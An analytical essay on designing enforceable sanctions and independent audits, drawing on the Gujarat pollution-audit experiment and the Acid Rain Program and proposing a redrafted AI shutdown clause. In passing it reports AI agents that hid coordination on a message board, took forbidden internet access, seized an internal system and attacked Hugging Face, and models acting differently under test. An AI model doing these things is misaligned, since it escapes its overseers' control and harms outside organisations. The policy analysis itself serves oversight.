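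Research on when workers use their authority to stop work relies mostly on interviews and observation, so it explains their reluctance better than it measures it. The title of a 2018 study by Weber and colleagues, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, sums up the conflict with production. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae argued in 2021 that workers often deal with a danger by changing how they do a job instead of formally stopping it. If so, a low number of recorded stops could mean either that workers are afraid to use their authority or that they solve problems earlier.

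### Chemical companies that policed themselves

An industry can also promise to supervise itself. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution and plant safety.

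King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme worked. The codes set out what companies should do but not how much they should reduce their pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone for this.

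Supporters of self-regulation expected peer pressure and shared expertise to change members' behaviour anyway, while critics expected some companies to join for the reputation and do little else. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

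The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later also found that membership did not reduce toxic pollution, but they found fewer accidents at members' plants. This may be because an explosion is costly to the company and visible to everyone, whereas neighbours may not notice a little more pollution. AI developers may likewise keep promises that prevent public embarrassment more reliably than promises about what happens inside their own systems.

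The industry later tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King now argues, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks.

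Companies can also break promises they made under threat. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

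These two findings are compatible. Regular inspection makes it harder for any company to break its promise unnoticed, while a company that volunteers only to escape punishment may lose interest once the threat passes. The companies in the study chose whether to make promises, so some of the difference may reflect how willing they already were to comply. On this evidence, pledges that AI developers made in the autumn of 2026, when investigations were already under way, deserve more scrutiny than pledges made without that pressure.

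### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system's written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

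Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
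2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the engineers would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

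The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other plants, which let them measure how often ordinary auditors misreported. The first two rows of the table cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and the last covers all the pollutants studied.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
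| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with the engineers | 29 points | 5 points |

Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. English juries had similarly undervalued stolen goods.

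The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement cannot be due only to better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Its threats were credible because about one plant in ten had its water or power cut off at least once in the year before the experiment.

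Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They expected the parts to reinforce one another. Without the repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. The reform also did nothing about missing audits. About three in ten plants submitted no report each year, although the regulator could close a plant for this. Some of these plants had shut down or disputed that the rule covered them.

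### Outside evaluators at AI developers

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR now has this role at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can see internal systems and talk to staff, but a regulator waiting for an incident report cannot. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the six days METR spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

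An evaluator can depend on a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not remove this pressure, because a developer could still refuse them access next time.

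California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. According to Random Length News, SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both.

Registration and standards resemble the safeguards Gujarat already had when its auditors were making up readings. The recommendations Newsom released in November go further. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, instead of letting developers hire them.

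Having the state assign auditors would bring California closer to the first part of the Gujarat reform. The recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service, so the companies would apparently keep paying the auditors themselves. A levy could instead go into a fund that pays the auditors, as in the second part of the reform. Jefferson Public Radio's list of the recommendations does not include repeat checks by a second evaluator or pay for accuracy.

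The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would leave more of the conflict of interest in place, because the largest developers would hire their own licensed verification organisations. GAO would report each year on whether the audit industry was still independent.

### Where the comparison with Gujarat is weak

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney against the same numerical limit. AI evaluators have no comparable measure of danger. Two competent teams can test the same model in good faith and disagree, because a small change in the instructions or tools can change what the model does. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could therefore discourage them from reporting an unusual but correct finding.

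Random checks also work better when auditors produce many reports. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, the most that one team could audit in a year. If engineers repeated each reading with a 20% probability and always recognised a false one, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

If each report had a 20% chance of a second check, an AI evaluator that falsified all three of its reports in a year would face only a 49% chance that any of them was rechecked (1 − 0.8³). A regulator would probably have to arrange a second check of every important report, which is feasible with a handful of developers if enough qualified people are available.

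Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas the Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three evaluators were available, particularly if one had worked for the developer before. A newly assigned team would also need time to learn the company's systems, and each change of evaluator would give more outsiders access to valuable secrets.

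A plant could clean up before an audit visit, but it could not easily fake its chimney emissions when the engineers arrived unannounced. AI evaluators often have less direct access and work from data that the developer supplies, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

Unlike AI evaluators, Boeing's representatives can delay a delivery by refusing to approve an aircraft, because it cannot enter service without a certificate. As Random Length News describes them, neither of California's new laws requires an auditor's approval before a model is released. An evaluator can publish a critical report if its contract allows, but the developer can release the model anyway.

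No AI regulator yet has an enforcement record like that of Gujarat's pollution board, which had cut off power and water to plants that broke the rules. The plants reduced their pollution because honest reports were likely to have consequences. If officials didn't act on an AI evaluator's findings, more honest reports might inform the public but give the developer little reason to change.

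## Writing a sanction that will be applied

A drafter has to decide how severe a sanction should be, and its severity affects how often anyone applies it. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time in other ways. If they care only about the average outcome, the sanction they weigh against that gain is

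E = p × f,

where p is the probability of the sanction and f is its size. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Under these assumptions, the cheapest policy is a very large fine that the state rarely imposes.

Becker noticed a weakness in this argument: judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. James Andreoni (1991) modelled this problem in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. A court that convicts only when it has no reasonable doubt becomes less likely to convict as the penalty rises, because a wrongful conviction would do more harm. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence can then encourage crime. Andreoni's result is theoretical, but judges and juries have often avoided harsh mandatory sentences.

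The percentages in this table are invented.

| Penalty | Share of cases in which enforcers apply it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 60% | $600,000 |
| $5 million | 20% | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | 7% | $700,000 |
| $20 million | 2% | $400,000 |

The $5 million penalty deters most, and the $20 million penalty deters less than the $1 million one. Enforcers would have to apply the $20 million penalty in more than 3% of cases for it to deter more than the $1 million penalty. Raising a penalty increases deterrence only if the amount grows by a larger factor than the probability of enforcers applying it shrinks. A drafter cannot know these percentages in advance, which is a reason to start with a moderate amount and review it once there is an enforcement record.

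### Where the model does not hold

The calculation assumes that offenders are indifferent to risk. Becker showed that a higher probability deters more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty only if offenders like taking risks. Cautious offenders fear a rare, large loss more than a likely, small one with the same average. A small company that a $20 million fine would bankrupt might take a 2% chance of that fine more seriously than a 60% chance of losing $1 million.

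Offenders also differ in what they can pay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is then generally less than the richest offenders own, whereas in the simple model the best fine is everything an offender owns.

A trivial fine will not deter a company even if it is certain to be applied. A company with OpenAI's revenue could pay $1 million every time and still save money by skipping a costly safety check. The model also leaves out the fact that a shutdown can prevent harm even if it deters nobody.

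### Sanctions that enforcers did apply

The US Acid Rain Program imposes an automatic fine for excess emissions. Since 1995 it has limited sulphur dioxide from power stations by requiring them to hold one tradable allowance for each ton they emit. Under *42 USC 7651j*, an operator that falls short owes $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and the money is "due and payable without demand". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also deducts the shortfall from the operator's allowances for a later year, so the operator cannot pay the fine instead of offsetting its excess emissions.

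In 2000, six of the 2,262 generating units in the program lacked allowances for a total of 54 tons of emissions. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2001) records penalties of $2,682 per ton, or $144,828 in total, and the deduction of 54 allowances. In 2004, the owners of four of the 3,391 units owed about $1.4 million, ten times what the missing allowances would have cost, according to *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* by three EPA employees (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006).

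Most large plants have monitors that measure emissions continuously. When a monitor fails, the plant must report substitute figures, which become less favourable to the plant as the monitor's reliability record worsens. EPA's software checks the data every quarter. After the year ends, operators have 60 days to buy any allowances they need. EPA then compares each operator's allowances with its emissions and writes to any operator that is short, who must pay within 30 days. The agency generally does not need to go to court.

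Plants run their own monitors and pay the people who test them, which is a conflict of interest. EPA audits the plants, can send observers to the tests, and requires a plant representative to certify the data under threat of a fine or imprisonment.

Complying was also cheap. Analysts had expected it to cost $400 to $1,000 per ton, but in 2000 an allowance cost between $130 and $155, and operators had 21.6 million allowances to cover 11.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2006) reports that every facility held enough allowances for its emissions in 2006, and EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports the same for 2022. The program therefore shows that officials will apply a modest automatic fine, but not that they would apply one that threatened to close a power station.

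The EU's carbon market also has a fixed fine per ton, but its 31 national regulators enforced it much less reliably. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechêzlepretre and Venmans, 2023) estimates that regulators should have collected about €13 billion in fines by 2020, excluding the disorderly first year. Public records show only €2.1 billion collected, or 16%, though they may omit some payments.

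A fixed fine is not automatic if officials can alter the record it depends on. Officially, an average of 1.2% of plants broke the rule each year, but the figure was 4% when Calel and colleagues applied the legal definition to the same plants. Regulators had let some plants count surplus allowances from earlier years, which the law treats as forfeited. They had also forgiven some late payments and changed the plants' official status afterwards.

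The European evidence is also a problem for Becker's model. Most plants complied even where regulators reported no enforcement, and differences in the probability and size of fines explained only 12% of the variation in compliance. Raising the fine may also have encouraged misreporting. After it rose from €40 to €100 per ton in 2008, statistical tests suggested that smaller plants, which faced looser monitoring rules, misreported more.

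American stock exchanges apply a mandatory shutdown within seconds. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. The exchanges applied this "circuit breaker" on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Nobody had to judge whether the fall was serious enough to stop trading, and everyone knew that the halt would soon end. The halts did not stop the fall on three of those days, when the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped.

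If an automatic trigger is too sensitive, the regulator may suspend it. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. The rule closed the market twice in four days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator then suspended the rule.

In many American states, a driver who fails or refuses a breath test loses their licence almost immediately, before any criminal conviction. The driver normally receives a temporary permit and can request a hearing. Using data from 46 states between 1976 and 2002, Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina estimated in a 2007 paper that immediate suspension reduced alcohol-related fatal crash involvement by about 5%, saving at least 800 lives a year. They found no clear effect from suspensions that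 followed a conviction. States changed other drink-driving laws during the same period, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomised trial, but it suggests that speed matters. Immediate suspension also avoids relying on the judges who were reluctant to impose even two days in jail for the same offence.

A swift and certain sanction can still fail to change behaviour. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme in Honolulu called HOPE, which sent people on probation to jail, usually for a few days, each time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In an early randomised trial, police arrested 21% of participants for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. A larger trial of about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, published in 2016, found no significant overall reduction in arrests, although staff had largely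 run the programme as intended. A legislature should therefore measure whether a sanction reduces harm as well as whether officials apply it.

### The case for discretion

Officials often know which offenders are worst, and a fixed rule can stop them from using that knowledge. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, inspecting some up to ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. Duflo and her colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

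Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite make a broader case for flexibility in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator start with persuasion, move on to warnings and fines if a company does not respond, and suspend or revoke its licence only as a last resort. If the company cooperates, the regulator becomes milder again. This saves costly sanctions for the companies that need them and avoids punishing companies that were trying to comply, which can make them resentful and secretive.

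That is a serious risk with AI, because the developer usually understands its models better than any official does. A rule written for today's models may also work badly for later ones. If the rule required a shutdown after every unauthorised connection, an agent that opened a public web page would face the same consequence as one that broke into a bank.

Even the Acid Rain Program relied on cooperation. Schakenbach and colleagues credit regular contact with plant operators for much of the program's success and say that operators often reported problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

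These strong arguments apply to some decisions more than others. The Gujarat experiment concerned where to inspect, not whether to act on a serious violation that inspectors have found. Gradual escalation works only if the regulator is willing to escalate, and America's mine-safety agency was unwilling for more than 30 years. A drafter can make a mild first response mandatory while letting officials choose where to inspect and how far to escalate.

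### Six choices for the drafter

The drafter first has to decide who determines whether the trigger has been met. An AI developer should not be the only judge of whether its model escaped. An outside evaluator could read the monitoring records directly, or the law could rely on evidence from a cloud provider or from the organisation whose systems the model entered. Treating missing data as the Acid Rain Program does would also help, since a developer would then gain nothing from a monitoring failure. The drawbacks are that more outsiders would see valuable secrets and that an honest technical fault may count against the developer.

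Officials have less reason to avoid an automatic step if it is small. Suspending one test or training run for 72 hours, for example, does little harm to hospitals and other customers. In other fields, American courts have accepted brief suspensions before a hearing. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a 90-day licence suspension for drivers who refused a breath test, partly because they could get a hearing immediately afterwards. But a small step may be too weak to contain a fast attack, so officials would still need a separate power to order a wider shutdown.

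Any deadline for the regulator should come with a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. If the suspension then ends automatically, delay becomes an easy way to avoid the sanction. If it continues indefinitely, the developer bears the whole burden of the regulator's slowness. Extending the suspension once, for a fixed period, splits that burden between them. Any short deadline will also lead to some rushed decisions.

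The rule should allow waivers, because officials who cannot lawfully make an exception are likely to look for an unlawful or hidden one, such as recording the event as something less serious. It should also require written, published reasons for each waiver, much as Cassidy proposes for prosecutors who drop a mandatory charge. Writing these reasons takes staff time, and attackers could learn from a careless explanation about a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. Officials may also copy the same vague paragraph into every decision.

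Someone outside the agency needs the power to make it act. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. But they can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A duty to "decide within 72 hours" is therefore much easier to enforce than a duty to "protect the public". The Clean Air Act already lets private citizens sue EPA for failing to perform such a duty, though they must show that the failure harmed them. A company could use such a lawsuit to harass a competitor, but that risk is smaller if the court can only order the agency to decide and can't dictate the decision.

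Finally, concealment needs its own penalty, and a small first sanction makes it more realistic to set that penalty high enough to work. If the regulator would discover one hidden incident in five, the concealment penalty has to be more than four times the sanction for the incident to deter hiding it. For a suspension that costs the developer $5 million, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million; for a $50 million shutdown, it would have to exceed $200 million. A heavy penalty may lead developers to report every trivial fault, which could make serious ones harder to spot. Limiting the penalty to deliberate concealment protects developers who make honest mistakes, but makes the case harder to prove.

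### A redrafted shutdown clause

The clause below adds a mandatory first step to the proposed AI Kill Switch Act and keeps the Secretary of Homeland Security's discretionary power to order a shutdown. Its periods and amounts are invented, and a real bill would need more precise definitions.

1. *Trigger.* A breach occurs when an AI model, whether or not the developer has released it, enters a computer system or network outside the limits in its written operating plan. No plan may permit entry into another organisation's private systems without that organisation's consent.
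2. *Evidence.* An evaluator whom the Agency appoints and pays shall have direct access to the developer's monitoring records. Within 24 hours of an alert, the evaluator shall decide whether a breach has occurred. Missing records count as a breach unless the developer proves otherwise.
3. *First step.* Once the evaluator confirms a breach, the developer shall suspend the activity involved for 72 hours. This duty does not depend on an order from the Agency.
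4. *Deadline.* Before the 72 hours end, the Agency shall decide whether the developer has repaired the cause. If not, the Agency shall extend the suspension by 14 days. If the Agency makes no decision, the suspension continues for seven days.
5. *Waiver.* The Agency may let the activity resume before the repair is complete, but shall publish its reasons within seven days. It may withhold technical details until the repair is complete.
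6. *Compelling a decision.* If the Agency misses its deadline, a state attorney general or any organisation whose systems the model entered may ask a court to order a decision within 48 hours.
7. *Concealment.* A developer that knowingly withholds an alert or alters a record shall pay 1% of its annual turnover, in addition to any other penalty.
8. *Unknown source.* If an organisation reports a break-in by an unidentified AI model, the Agency shall ask every frontier developer within 24 hours to search its records. Each developer shall answer within 48 hours.

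The next table applies the clause to the Hugging Face incident as an illustration only. It assumes that the evaluator would have received each alert and confirmed a breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | A suspension of at least 72 hours |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alarm to the cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue | A suspension until at least 30 June |
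| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July | A suspension until at least 8 July, or about 22 July if the Agency found the repair incomplete |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Another suspension, if an alert reached the evaluator |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI system | Answers from all frontier developers by 19 July |

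The 72-hour suspensions alone might only have delayed the attack. On 5 July the people leading OpenAI's response did not understand the agents' message board, and the Agency might also have accepted an incomplete repair. If the Agency had extended the suspension, the tests would have been offline on 11 July. An evaluator who had seen the alert in late May would have had a better chance of understanding the problem. The search duty would have identified OpenAI's models at most a day or so before the company's staff made the connection on 20 July, too late to prevent anything.

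A clause written after an incident will fit that incident, so this exercise is weak evidence of how the clause would handle the next one. The clause would also stop a lot of work. California alleges 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI. If each had led to one 72-hour suspension, the total would be at least 240 days, spread over separate activities and possibly overlapping. Many of those suspensions might have followed minor faults.

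A developer could still weaken the clause by writing very broad operating plans or by making its monitors less sensitive. The evaluator would need to review both, and the developer would probably complain that this review gave an outsider control over its research.

### Figures that can reveal bypass

An auditor checking whether officials and developers obey such a clause should ask for the number of cases at every stage, from alerts to completed suspensions. Compliance can look perfect at the last stage if the difficult cases dropped out earlier. The figures below can show where that happened, although each warning sign also has an innocent explanation.

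| Figure to request | Possible sign of bypass | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, confirmed breaches and completed suspensions each month | The share of alerts that evaluators confirm drops after the rule takes effect | More sensitive monitors raise more false alarms |
| Damage estimates and test scores near a legal threshold | Many results fall just below it and few just above | Developers took precautions to stay below it |
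| Events that staff moved to a less serious category | The number rises before a major release | New evidence showed that the events were minor |
| Changes to dates or records after a deadline | The changes turn breaches into compliance | Staff corrected clerical errors |
| Waivers for each developer and from each official | One developer receives most of them, for similar reasons | That developer runs far more tests |
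| Penalties owed and penalties collected | A large gap remains year after year | Appeals are still in progress |
| Incidents that outsiders reported before the developer did | Their share rises | More outsiders are looking for incidents |
| Results from a second evaluator who checks the same records | The original evaluator regularly finds fewer breaches | The two used different methods |
| Hours of missing monitoring records | The gaps cluster around alerts | One fault caused both the alert and the gap |

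If there are too few serious AI incidents for statistical tests, an auditor could read every file and interview the people who made each decision. Minor alerts will be more numerous, so they are better for finding patterns.

The auditor also needs figures from before the rule takes effect. If evaluators confirm 30% of alerts in the rule's first year, that could mean officials are avoiding suspensions or that most alerts are false. A comparable figure from the previous year would help distinguish the two, but only if developers had to keep records of alerts before a confirmed breach had any consequences.
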